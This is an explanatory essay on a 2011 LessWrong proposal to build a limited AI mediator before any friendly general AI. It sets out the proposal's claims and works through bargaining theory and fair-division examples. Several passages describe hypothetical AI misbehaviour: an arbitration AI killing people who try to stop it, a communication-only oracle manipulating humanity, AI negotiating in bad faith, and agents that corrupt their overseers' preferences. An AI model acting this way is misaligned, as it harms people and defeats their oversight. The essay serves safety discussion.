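# Building limited AI systems that settle simple disputes before building friendly general AI

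## The proposal and the claims inside it

One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from harming people, is that developers should first build a limited AI that can bring two people in a simple dispute to an agreement, and only then build, or trust, a far more capable friendly general AI. The idea goes back to a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, under a September 2011 post. The reasoning is that nobody would accept an AI as friendly if it could not peacefully resolve even a small quarrel.

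A general AI is a system that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. A friendly AI is a general AI whose effects on people are good by their own considered standards. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for AI systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He was describing outward behaviour, regardless of the machinery that produces it, and one of his quick summaries included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Because that list includes coercion, a friendly AI has some reason to prefer settlements that nobody has to enforce.

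A seed AI is a starting program meant to improve itself until it becomes far more capable. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the worry about such programs to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would reveal further ones, and the machines would soon far surpass human intelligence. If that happens fast, the builders may have no chance to correct the goal they gave the program.

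Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would improve itself quickly in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. In a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one participant recalled that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had given probabilities between 20% and 80% to the steps of the argument, which were that AI is possible this century, that it then improves itself explosively, and that disaster follows. He thought that multiplying these probabilities gave 10–20%.

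### A request for backup plans

The comment was a response to "Wanted: backup plans for 'seed AI turns out to be easy'", a post by Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum. The archive on GreaterWrong (2011), a mirror of LessWrong, lists the post with a date of 28 September 2011 and 64 comments.

Wei Dai thought it would be better to copy human brains into software, or to make humans more intelligent, than to work on friendly AI. The resulting minds could then solve the remaining problems. Some people answered that seed AI might prove much easier than either, in which case the world would quickly need a theory of friendliness. The leading candidate was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Wei Dai considered this a terrible backup because it involved so many hard philosophical and engineering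 problems that it would probably arrive too late.

So he asked for a more modest goal for a seed AI, one simple enough that a team could specify and implement it correctly in a fairly short time. The goal did not have to produce a friendly AI directly, as long as it made a good outcome more likely in the end. His example was a seed AI that simulates the whole Earth many times, years or decades ahead, while a team of humans picks the best outcome to release into the real world.

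He modelled the request on an earlier thread, *The Friendly AI Game*. In that game, one player proposes a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the AI tries to get the highest score it can. The other players explain how a superhuman AI with that function would do something hideous. The comment about disputes was therefore an emergency plan, posted where others were expected to reply by showing how it would fail.

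### What the commenter proposed

The system listens to people's disagreements and works out whether two people really disagree. It then uses their contact details to reach them and present arguments. If both end up agreeing that they agree, the system earns utility. The commenter named it an "Arbitration/Negotiation AI", but it cannot bind anyone, so it is closer to a mediator, who helps disputants reach their own agreement, than to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. Its reward depends on what the two people declare at the end, so it earns as much utility from a lopsided settlement as from a fair one if both accept it.

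The system would earn more for settling a new kind of argument than for settling a familiar one. The commenter tentatively suggested that each later settlement of the same kind should earn half as much as the first, which can be read in two ways. Let the first settlement earn *u*. If every repeat earns *u*/2, then *n* settlements of one kind earn *u*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. This total grows without limit, and two repeats earn as much as one new kind of argument. If the reward halves again with each repeat, the total is *u* + *u*/2 + *u*/4 and so on, which never reaches 2*u*, so all the repeats together earn less than one new kind of argument. The second reading better fits the commenter's aim of stopping the system from resolving the same argument for ever. Neither reading defines a "kind" of argument, and the rewards would depend heavily on that definition.

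The only prohibition is that the system must not suggest violence, since a duel to the death would also end the disagreement. If it hints at violence, someone outside the system shuts it down at once, even if violence really would have solved the problem.

The commenter thought the system was very unlikely to run out of control, because it can only send arguments and gains only when more than one human consents. The commenter also expected it to come to value human life, since every living person might disagree with somebody else and is therefore a possible source of reward. If it talked people out of disagreements that might lead to wars, it would also reduce the danger of war, though the commenter granted that humanity faces other dangers.

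That last hope goes beyond the simple disputes the design is meant to settle. A simple dispute has a few identified parties, a bounded subject and a fallback that everyone can live with if they reach no agreement. Two neighbours arguing over a fence fit this description well, but two states on the edge of war usually don't, and it isn't obvious how a system that writes to two individuals could be extended to states.

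The commenter then suggested building an even simpler program before the seed, called a "Seed Seed Program". It works in a formal, text-only setting with two rational people whose disagreement has a known solution. One of them pretends to hold misconceptions and willingly admits them if the program asks. The program has to recognise that the two disagree and find the misconception, and it stops as soon as they agree. This would test detection and questioning, but not how a mediator handles two people who have their facts right and still disagree about, for example, where a fence should go.

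The two designs are limited in very different ways. The first is a seed AI, which its builders expect to become more intelligent. They restrict its goal and its means of acting but let its ability grow. The preliminary program is limited in all three respects, so it is a much better example of a precursor system, a deliberately limited system that people build before a more capable one, to learn from it or to use it in building the next.

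### The replies

The most direct attack came in a sarcastic list of eight suggestions that its writer considered horrible.

- An AI of roughly human intelligence with the goal of arbitrating disagreements might fill the universe with stupid, arguing humans and kill everyone who tried to stop it.
- It might exploit one argument over and over, a charge that ignores the bonus for novelty but keeps some force if every repeat earns a flat half.
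- An AI meant to do only small, safe things has no idea which things are small and safe.

Other participants doubted the exercise as a whole, or raised problems with neighbouring plans that apply to this one as well.

- The likeliest way to find out that seed AI is easy is that somebody has already switched one on.
- While careful people spend years studying safe AIs, somebody foolish or malicious will eventually build one that is smarter than humans.
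- Somebody could steal a tame problem-solving AI, or take it by force.
- There is no substitute for solving the problem of friendliness itself.

These objections are to the goal, the safety of the system and the time it would take, not to the claim that a friendly AI would have to be able to settle disputes.

### Four claims

It is possible to accept that and reject the rest of the plan, because the plan contains several claims which the comment runs together:

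1. The *necessity claim*: a friendly general AI must be able to settle disputes peacefully, which means reaching outcomes that the parties accept without force, threats or deception.
2. The *order claim*: people should build this ability, and show that it works, in a limited system first.
3. The *evidence claim*: success in the limited system is a reason to trust a more capable one.
4. The *safety assumption*: the limited system is itself safe to build.

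The commenter defends the safety assumption by pointing out that the system can only send arguments, gains only with human consent and should come to value human life. The argument for the necessity claim is shorter and breaks off mid-sentence. In it, the commenter asks the reader to imagine somebody presenting a friendly AI with the caveat that it cannot resolve even simple disputes peacefully, and leaves the reader to supply the reaction. The commenter calls the system a "necessary step" towards friendly AI, but the thought experiment shows at most that friendly AI needs the skill, not that the skill should be developed early, as a separate step in a different system.

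A surgeon must be able to stitch a wound, but it doesn't follow that students should master stitching, and pass a test in it, before they learn anything else. A medical school could teach it alongside anatomy, or leave the test to the final year. There may be good reasons to put stitching first, such as cheap practice pads and the chance to spot clumsy students early, but these are facts about training and can't be deduced from a surgeon's need to stitch. Similarly, a general AI might learn to settle disputes in the course of becoming general, and its builders could test for that ability then.

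The necessity claim is stronger than it looks. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. On his account, a perfectly friendly traffic controller sends the cars to whichever side is actually safer. The controller finds the right answer, but it does not settle the dispute in the sense the necessity claim requires, since half the legislature may still be furious. Someone who thinks a friendly AI only needs to be right will not accept the claim without further argument.

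Cox (2015), in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, comes close to accepting this claim. He considers mainstream ethical theories a poor fit for human-friendly general AI because they look for universal principles through a single line of reasoning, and he recommends a framework built on conflict resolution and negotiation. This puts dispute settlement at the centre of a friendly AI's ethics, but it gives no reason to build a separate, limited dispute-settler first. One could therefore accept Cox's whole argument and still reject the claim about order.

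The claim that limited systems should come first needs its own support, and the 2012 discussion in *AI Risk and Opportunity* shows what that might look like. The participants were debating a different first step, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. Its defender said that an oracle would make some experiments possible, whereas building a friendly AI directly means getting the theory right with no opportunity to test it. A critic replied that an oracle is much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a friendly one, because the problem of ethics remains. Another suggestion was that researchers should decide which experiments they want and then build limited AIs only for those. The dispute-settler is easiest to defend as an experiment of this kind, with a narrow question, though somebody would still have to say what the experiment is meant to find out.

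The evidence claim is one possible reason for the order claim, but it requires inferring from a limited system to a more capable one, and from skill at settling disputes to good effects in general. The second inference is like judging from a surgeon's neat stitches whether the surgeon will operate on people who do not need it. A precursor might also be useful for building later systems, as in Steve Omohundro's strategy of using each limited system to help build the next, or it might be worth having for its own sake. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes cheap, quick dispute resolution by verifiably neutral AI among potential near-term technologies for helping people coordinate.

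The proposal assumes that a limited system would be safe, but limits don't guarantee safety. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky saw no reason why an AI that only reports its predictions should be infeasible. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that the process of calculating an answer must also be safe, and must not, for example, turn the planet into computing hardware. A system that only sends arguments could also do harm by influencing people. One player in *The Friendly AI Game* imagined an oracle whose answer convinces most of humanity that life is worthless, and explained that "limiting the AI's power to mere communication doesn't imply safety".

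Yudkowsky had ruled out safety measures that depend on an AI's limited intelligence, because they might work well in the short term but would fail utterly in the long term. Such measures may be enough for a precursor system, which has to stay safe only until its builders have finished with it. The preliminary program, with one actor and one planted misconception, would surely stay safe that long. But it would do so because it is so weak, and the weaker a system is, the less evidence its good behaviour provides about a strong one.

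## Why a friendly general AI might need to settle disputes

An AI that serves more than one person will eventually receive conflicting wishes. Suppose a couple buys a household robot, and one wants the bedroom window open at night while the other wants it shut. Even if the robot does nothing, the window will be either open or shut, and one of them won't get their wish. A friendly AI therefore has to deal with conflicting wishes somehow. As with the Dexters and the Sinisters, picking the right answer would not be enough for the necessity claim, because the couple must also accept it.

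### Acting where wishes agree

Coherent extrapolated volition, the plan that Wei Dai thought would arrive too late, is largely a way around such conflicts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. The AI would apply the same reasoning to everyone. It would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, had the character they wish to have, and had grown up further with others. It would then look for wishes on which humankind agrees and act on those.

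Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence. It rises with how many people share a wish and how strongly they hold it, and falls with opposition. Unlike in majority voting, a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity may outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. The AI leaves people's options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. If people's wishes are too unpredictable or self-contradictory, a young AI leaves the problem pending, calls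 a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing.

On this account, a friendly AI acts where better-informed versions of people agree and mostly stays out of other disputes. Staying out is neutral only if everyone can live with things as they are. Suppose an upstream village wants a dam and a downstream village doesn't. An AI that waits for them to agree gives the downstream village what it wants for as long as they disagree. People who prefer the status quo will tend to have the same advantage in other disputes, because blocking an action takes less support than approving one.

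A related worry led Yudkowsky to change his mind in the middle of the essay. If the AI's initial rules required compromise, people could hardly ever remove that requirement, because they would have to compromise on how to remove it. He therefore took the rules about coherence out of the core design, unless they could be included without making it too hard to change, and treated them as features of a pleasant world that humanity might choose. A sufficiently large and determined group might then be able to rewrite the whole system, which leaves minorities more exposed. He granted that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, it was "a real possibility" that the 80% would vote to disenfranchise the rest.

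When a correspondent objected to the coercion, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can only learn about inalienable rights from the people who believe in them. He said that programmers who wrote in their own bill of rights would be taking over the world, though he guessed that humanity would add one later. He offered a safeguard called a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve it or stop the AI, but cannot change anything.

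The 20% would not have accepted this outcome, so it isn't a peaceful settlement. The AI wouldn't try to persuade them either. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. The machine in the LessWrong comment is nearly the opposite, since it only argues. If Yudkowsky's AI counts as friendly, the necessity claim in its full form is false. But one could deny that it is friendly, since it is hard to see how its effects could be good by the considered standards of people it lets others disenfranchise.

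Yudkowsky did want to settle one dispute in advance, the one over what the AI should be for. He looked for a design that would give nobody a motive to fight over it. He imagined competent and unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was writing the same kind of program. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore them. The best they could do was tell him to allow for his own errors and to include the whole world, and then they ought to take this advice themselves. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether two projects that cautious would still have anything to fight over.

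### One machine with two owners

Yudkowsky's AI corrects people's beliefs before it consults their wishes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead considered a machine whose owners want different things and keep their different beliefs. The owners could be a couple, two companies or two states. If they can't agree on how the machine should behave, they may get separate machines, which could lead to quarrels between household robots or an arms race between states. Critch assumes the owners will look for a *Pareto optimal* policy, which means that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

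The obvious method is to give each owner a fixed weight and let the machine maximise the weighted sum of what they expect to gain. Critch proves that this can fail when their beliefs differ. At each step, a Pareto optimal machine has to choose the action that makes this sum as large as possible:

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w* is an owner's starting weight. *P* is the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given its past actions, and *E* is the utility the owner now expects from the action. Because *P* multiplies *w*, the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better has more influence over what the machine does next.

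In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will find a cake and either split it or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. If both start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

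| What the robot does with a red cake | Score with fixed weights (0.5 and 0.5) | Score with shifted weights (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all of it to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Gives all of it to Bob | 15 | 3 |

With fixed equal weights, the robot always splits the cake, so Alice and Bob each get 20. With shifting weights, it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green, which is in effect a bet between them. Before the robot looks, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

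The shift carries over to later decisions. Suppose a second cake arrives the next day, its value adds to that of the first, and both owners think its colour is independent of the first cake's. If both cakes are red, the weights are 0.81 to 0.01 in Alice's favour, so she gets the second cake too. If one is red and the other green, the weights are 0.09 each, and the robot splits the second cake.

But Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the colour of the first cake, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas an even split gives them 40 between them. If the tint is as random as a coin toss, the bet is worth only 15 to each of them on average. If an AI treated them the way Yudkowsky's would treat Fred, it would correct their beliefs about the sensor and then split the cake. Critch's machine has to use each owner's beliefs, however wrong. He assumes that Alice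 and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already decided not to change their own. He grants that this is unrealistic if one of them has seen something the other hasn't, and suggests that they might then trade information for weight. Showing them both the sensor's manual would probably help them more than having a machine settle their bet.

Critch lists other gaps. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, because a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto optimal. It also doesn't guarantee either owner more than the *disagreement point*, which is what each owner gets without an agreement. And an owner may exaggerate how good that fallback is to get a larger weight.

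Alice and Bob themselves have to negotiate before anyone switches the machine on, and the machine then carries out their agreement. Critch's result therefore supports a weaker claim than the commenter's: a shared AI needs some prior agreement about how to handle its owners' disagreements. The machine would have to negotiate only if something came up that the agreement did not cover, which might happen after about a week with a household robot.

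### Asking people instead of calculating for them

Cox would object to both schemes because in each, one machine calculates the answer alone, as a judge might. He illustrates what this misses with a case from Michael Sandel's Harvard course on justice. Students consider whether a doctor should kill a healthy, unconscious patient to save four others who each need a new vital organ. One student proposed taking the organs from one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Sandel said the idea was interesting but spoiled the point of the example. Cox thinks teachers should encourage this sort of thinking, since good negotiators also look for options that nobody has yet considered.

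Cox draws his methods from *Getting to Yes*, a well-known handbook on negotiation. Its advice includes looking for the interests behind people's stated positions and inventing options from which both sides gain. If one person wants the window open because the room is hot and the other wants it shut because of the traffic, a quiet fan would satisfy both. According to Cox, no party can define such an outcome in advance or calculate it alone with an algorithm, because talking changes what people take their interests and options to be. He still thought an AI could learn to take part. Eight years later, in *Smarter planet or wiser earth?*, Cox (2023) argued that AI systems may be becoming capable of this kind of reasoning.

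Cox replaces the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule", which is to do unto others "as they would have us do unto them". People are bad at imagining what someone very different from them wants, and usually the best way to find out is to ask. The rule can't be followed literally when two people want incompatible things, which Cox acknowledges with the example of a family of seven planning a picnic. He concludes that it is a guideline about what kind of agreement to look for. He adds that it needs exceptions, because negotiators may all agree to something that harms people who are absent, and because some people cannot or will not negotiate constructively.

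Cox's more serious caveat is that an AI with this training could still develop interests or an ideology that made it unfriendly, and its skill at negotiation would then only make it more dangerous. It might negotiate in bad faith, as Hitler did with Chamberlain. Or it might not bother to pretend, like the Athenians Cox recalls from Thucydides, who demanded that the weakly defended island of Melos surrender completely and offered no moral justification, only the fact that they were stronger.

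Cox argues from ignorance that a friendly AI needs to be able to settle disputes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI that could reliably predict people's answers would not need to ask them. The best reason to believe the claim seems to me to be that people may care about being asked. A couple might accept a fan after talking it over, but both resent it if a machine had predicted their consent and installed it. If acceptance depends on taking part, prediction cannot replace the conversation.

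### Conflicts that no overseer wanted

AI systems can also be parties to a conflict, as the couple and the two villages are. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue that *intent-aligned* systems, which try to do what their overseers want, could still get into conflicts that none of the overseers would endorse on reflection.

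The second post, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, begins with the old puzzle of why rational parties go to war when they would all prefer some other outcome. One reason is private information. A country may attack because it thinks its rival will probably give in, and turn out to be wrong. Another is that the parties can't bind themselves to an agreement. Two countries that both want an indivisible holy site could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result. The parties may also commit to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

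This last kind of conflict can arise without any disobedience. Suppose two AI systems negotiate over 100 units of water for two towns, and each must commit in advance to demanding either 40 or 60. Each town gets what its system demands, unless both systems demand 60, in which case the talks collapse and neither town gets anything. A system that demands 40 is certain to get it, while demanding 60 yields an expected 60 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the other system demands 40. Demanding 60 is therefore better whenever *p* is above two thirds. If each system puts *p* at 0.75, it expects 45 units from demanding 60, so both do so and both towns go without water, although each system was trying to get as much as it could for its own town.

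Clifton and his co-authors agree that it would often help for each system to check with its overseer first, but they describe cases in which it would not. A system may already have locked itself into a design that prevents it from disclosing information or making credible promises. It may have unintentionally corrupted its overseer's preferences, so that the overseer approves something he or she would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have left the overseer unable to intervene.

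These arguments are about what could happen and are not backed by experiments showing how often it would. The authors expect the real disagreements to be about likelihood and scale. The arguments also concern a different skill from the one the commenter had in mind. The systems in the water example need to notice that their demands may conflict and to leave themselves a way to back out, and being able to calm two angry neighbours would not help them much with that.

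### Doing without the skill

A friendly AI might leave disputes to courts and voters. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only humans should run the authoritative ways of resolving conflicts. Humans already have institutions for this, and on this view the technical task is to make AI systems internalise them. The approach is attractive because people often accept a ruling they dislike if they accept the court, and no AI is accepted by everybody in that way.

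This reply shows that a friendly AI need not settle every serious dispute itself. For a boundary claim or a constitutional question, it may be enough that the AI recognises the disagreement, knows whose decision it is and avoids deciding it by its own conduct in the meantime. But people don't go to court or hold a vote over a small quarrel about a bedroom window. The case that a friendly AI must settle disputes is therefore strongest for small quarrels like this, which the commenter had in mind, because the AI has to act promptly and no institution will tell it what to do.

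A second reply is that an AI could serve a single principal, the person or group whose wishes it follows, and stay within the law. A good lawyer does this and isn't considered unfriendly for declining to mediate. Such an AI may also be a more realistic prospect than one with good values of its own. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* calls it wishful thinking to expect the second kind to be just as easy to build and just as likely.

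Such an AI might not be friendly to anyone else. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that systems that always try to do what their operators want would create catastrophic risks of their own. Cox points out that the owner could be a rogue state or a ruthless corporation. Legal limits would prevent some of the harm, but they are weakest between states, where often no court can enforce a ruling.

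An AI with only one principal can still get into disputes, because it will meet the AI systems of other principals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* cites a standard view in international relations that nations struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely, even when they would prefer peace, because they cannot reliably commit to it. The same post raises the hope that stable agreements could avert some of the worst outcomes when some AI systems are well aligned and others less so. An AI with one principal therefore needs to be able to make and keep agreements with others, though it doesn't need a mediator's skills.

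The third reply is that the skill will come as a by-product of general ability. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects every major participant to have superhuman advice. Even an AI that merely follows orders would presumably warn its owner that an order leads to disaster, and it could point out a cooperative alternative if there were one. Clifton gives further grounds for optimism, suggesting that very capable systems might let their rivals inspect copies of them, or that two rivals might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

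This reply concedes the necessity claim, since a skill that arrives late is still a skill the AI has. It denies only that anyone needs to arrange for it, and Clifton gives several reasons to doubt that:

- Designing a more transparent successor may take so long that a system which tries it falls behind its rivals.
- The ability to start a destructive conflict may come well before the ability to prevent one.
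- What determines a system's willingness to fight may be too complex to disclose in a form that others can check.

Better commitment doesn't remove the problem in the water example either, and it could make threats more common by making them more credible. Some conflict has causes other than a lack of ability. If developers select the systems that do best *relative* to their opponents, they reward a system for harming an opponent even when doing so leaves the system itself worse off. Becoming more intelligent won't stop a system from harming its opponents if it has learned to value doing so.

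After this reply, the necessity claim is only that a general AI must be able to avoid and settle conflicts by the time it can do serious damage in one, and that it must want to. Whether builders must first develop the skill in a separate system depends on how much warning they get.

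## How a limited system can settle a simple dispute

Ann and Ben are separating, and they can't agree on who gets the house, the car and the piano. A mediator, whether a person or a program, would take them through roughly five steps:

1. Identify the parties and their interests. Ben may want the piano because he gives lessons on it or because it was his mother's, and the reason affects what he would accept instead.
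2. Establish the disagreement point. If the talks fail, a court will sell everything and halve the money.
3. Generate options. Ann and Ben could share the car, sell it, or let one of them buy the other out.
4. Choose an option to recommend.
5. Obtain consent. Both of them have to prefer the recommendation to the court sale.

Economists have studied the fourth step most closely. Much of it is arithmetic, which even a very limited program can do once somebody supplies the numbers. Getting the numbers from two people who are angry with each other takes conversation, and a language model might help with that.

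### Dividing the gain from a deal

Suppose Ann and Ben each spread 100 points over the three things, according to how much they want them.

| | House | Car | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Suppose also that each of them thinks half the money from a court sale is worth 50 points. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among the deals that beat such a fallback. His rule, the *Nash bargaining solution*, picks the outcome that maximises

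(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it gets at the disagreement point, so each bracket is that party's gain from agreeing. Because the rule multiplies the gains, lopsided deals score badly. Gains of 12 and 12 give 144, while gains of 20 and 4 give 80.

Ann cares more about the house and Ben about the piano, so each gets that item, which leaves the car. If Ann gets a share *s* of it, she gains 30*s* points over the court sale and Ben gains 20(1 − *s*). The product of their gains is 600*s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half. So they share the car equally, and Ann ends up with 65 points and Ben with 60.

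Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal, like the policy that Critch's owners look for.
- If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- The outcome stays the same if one party's utilities are rescaled, for example if Ben uses 1,000 points instead of 100.
- Removing options that the rule would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

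These conditions assume more than they seem to. The symmetry condition means that only utilities and fallbacks matter, so who paid for the piano or who will be poorer after the separation is irrelevant unless it changes those numbers. The rescaling condition means that the rule never compares Ann's happiness with Ben's, so it can't favour the one who needs the car more. The last condition is the most disputed. If Ann loses her chance of a very good deal, Nash's rule ignores the loss unless it would have chosen that deal, though one might think the loss weakens her claim.

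The rule also rewards a strong fallback. If Ben hires a better lawyer and can expect 56 points from the court, his share of the car rises from 50% to 65%. He then gets 63 points and Ann gets 60.5. Ben can reasonably refuse less than he could get elsewhere, but the formula would also reward Ann for threatening to smash the piano, because her threat would lower Ben's fallback. A system meant to settle disputes peacefully therefore has to decide which fallbacks are legitimate before it calculates anything, and Nash's axioms do not help with that.

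### Adjusted Winner

Another method, *Adjusted Winner*, aims for equal scores instead. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised it to divide several things between two people. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, list proposed uses from divorces to border conflicts, and mention that New York University patented the method and licensed it to the firm Fair Outcomes.

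It has two phases. First, each thing goes to whoever gave it more points. Ann gets the house and the car, worth 80 points to her, and Ben gets the piano, worth 50 to him. Ann is ahead, so in the second phase she hands things over until their scores are equal. She begins with whatever has the lowest ratio of her points to Ben's, because that costs her least for each point he gains. The ratio is 50/30, or about 1.67, for the house and 30/20, or 1.5, for the car, so the car goes first. If she gives up a share *t* of it, the scores are equal when

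80 − 30*t* = 50 + 20*t*

This gives *t* = 0.6. Ben gets 60% of the car, and both of them end up with 62 points.

Aziz and colleagues explain that if both parties are honest, the result is Pareto optimal and neither would prefer the other's share. They also prove that no other Pareto optimal procedure gives both sides equal scores and splits at most one item.

In practice, 60% of a car probably means selling it and splitting the money, which works only if the money is as good as the car. The method also assumes that points for separate items can be added together. If the house is miles from the nearest bus stop, it may be worth much less to Ann without the car, and her 50 points for it would then be misleading.

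Unlike Nash's rule, Adjusted Winner ignores the disagreement point. If Ben could expect 65 points from the court, he would turn down 62, even though a deal that gave him 66 and Ann 56 would be better for both than court. A mediator that relied on Adjusted Winner alone would miss this deal.

A bigger problem is lying. Ann and Ben have lived together for years, so she may have a good idea of his values. Suppose she reports 35 points for the house, 21 for the car and 44 for the piano. She still narrowly outbids Ben on the house and the car, so the procedure calculates that she has 56 points to his 50, and she gives up only about 15% of the car to correct the difference. By her true values she ends up with about 75.6 points, while Ben gets about 52.9. If she copied his values even more closely, she could get almost 80.

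Ben can play the same trick. Suppose he reports 45, 28 and 27, which is close to Ann's true values.

| | Ann's true score | Ben's true score |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Only Ann lies | 75.6 | 52.9 |
| Only Ben lies | 52.6 | 68.3 |
| Both lie | 38.1 | 39.1 |

If both of them lie, Ann gets the piano and Ben gets the car and most of the house, so each loses what they wanted most. This resembles the two towns' water talks, in which a greedy demand helped a town only if the other town made a modest one.

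Aziz and colleagues point out that a person who reports truthfully always gets at least half of the total value by their own valuation, whatever the other person reports. This is why Ben keeps more than 50 points when only Ann lies, and why both can fall below 50 when both lie. But a person can often do better by lying. If the procedure breaks ties in a fixed order, there are disputes in which, whatever the two parties report, at least one could gain by changing their report. If one party may instead break ties in their own favour, there is always a pair of reports where neither party could gain by changing their own, and the two scores then add up to at least three quarters of the total they would reach if both were honest. These results assume that each party knows the other's values, which is plausible for a couple but much less so for strangers.

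### What private information rules out

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, for one common kind of dispute, any procedure in which no one gains by lying must lack some other desirable property.

Suppose Ann wants to sell her bicycle to a neighbour. She would take anything above 50, and the neighbour would pay anything below 80, but neither knows the other's limit. Any price between 50 and 80 would be good for both. But if Ann pretends she needs 75 and the neighbour pretends 55 is the most they can pay, there is no sale.

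A mediator could remove the temptation to lie by charging the neighbour Ann's stated minimum and paying Ann the neighbour's stated maximum. Neither could gain by lying, because each person's statement would affect only whether the sale happens, not how much that person pays or receives. But the neighbour would pay 50 and Ann would receive 80, so the mediator would have to cover the difference of 30.

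The theorem shows that no procedure avoids this kind of problem altogether. It assumes that the buyer and the seller each know only their own value, that these values are independent, and that either of them might turn out to value the thing more. No procedure then has all four of these properties:

- The sale takes place whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by being honest if the other is.
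- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside puts in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how much of the possible gain a mediator has to give up in a simple case. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best procedure without a subsidy completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. It misses 7 out of every 16 sales that would have benefited both sides, but these are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still achieves about 84% of the possible gain.

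A more intelligent mediator can't avoid this by asking better questions, since the theorem covers every procedure, including many rounds of conversation, as long as both sides answer strategically. The mediator has to change the situation, either by subsidising the deal, as in the bicycle example, or by getting independent evidence of what the parties want. An arbitrator could make taking part compulsory. Yudkowsky's AI, which models people's minds, would not have to rely on their answers, but few people would want a neighbourhood mediator to have that ability.

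Some disputes are easier to settle than a sale. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that two people who own something in equal shares, and whose valuations of it come from the same range of possibilities, can divide it efficiently without a subsidy. Neither knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling, so misstating its value is riskier than in a sale. A separating couple with a jointly owned car may therefore have a better chance of settling efficiently than two strangers haggling over a bicycle.

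### Why people fight when a deal exists

Negotiations can also fail because the parties disagree about what will happen without a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is expensive. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result in advance and avoid the expense.

Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any share above 50, and B should accept any share above 30, so both do better than fighting if A gets between 50 and 70. This *bargaining range* is 20 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

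Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A insists on at least 80 − 10 = 70. B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and will let A have at most 60, so no split satisfies both. More generally, a settlement exists unless A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate by more than the two sides would lose in total by fighting. Here the estimates differ by 30 points, and the total loss is only 20.

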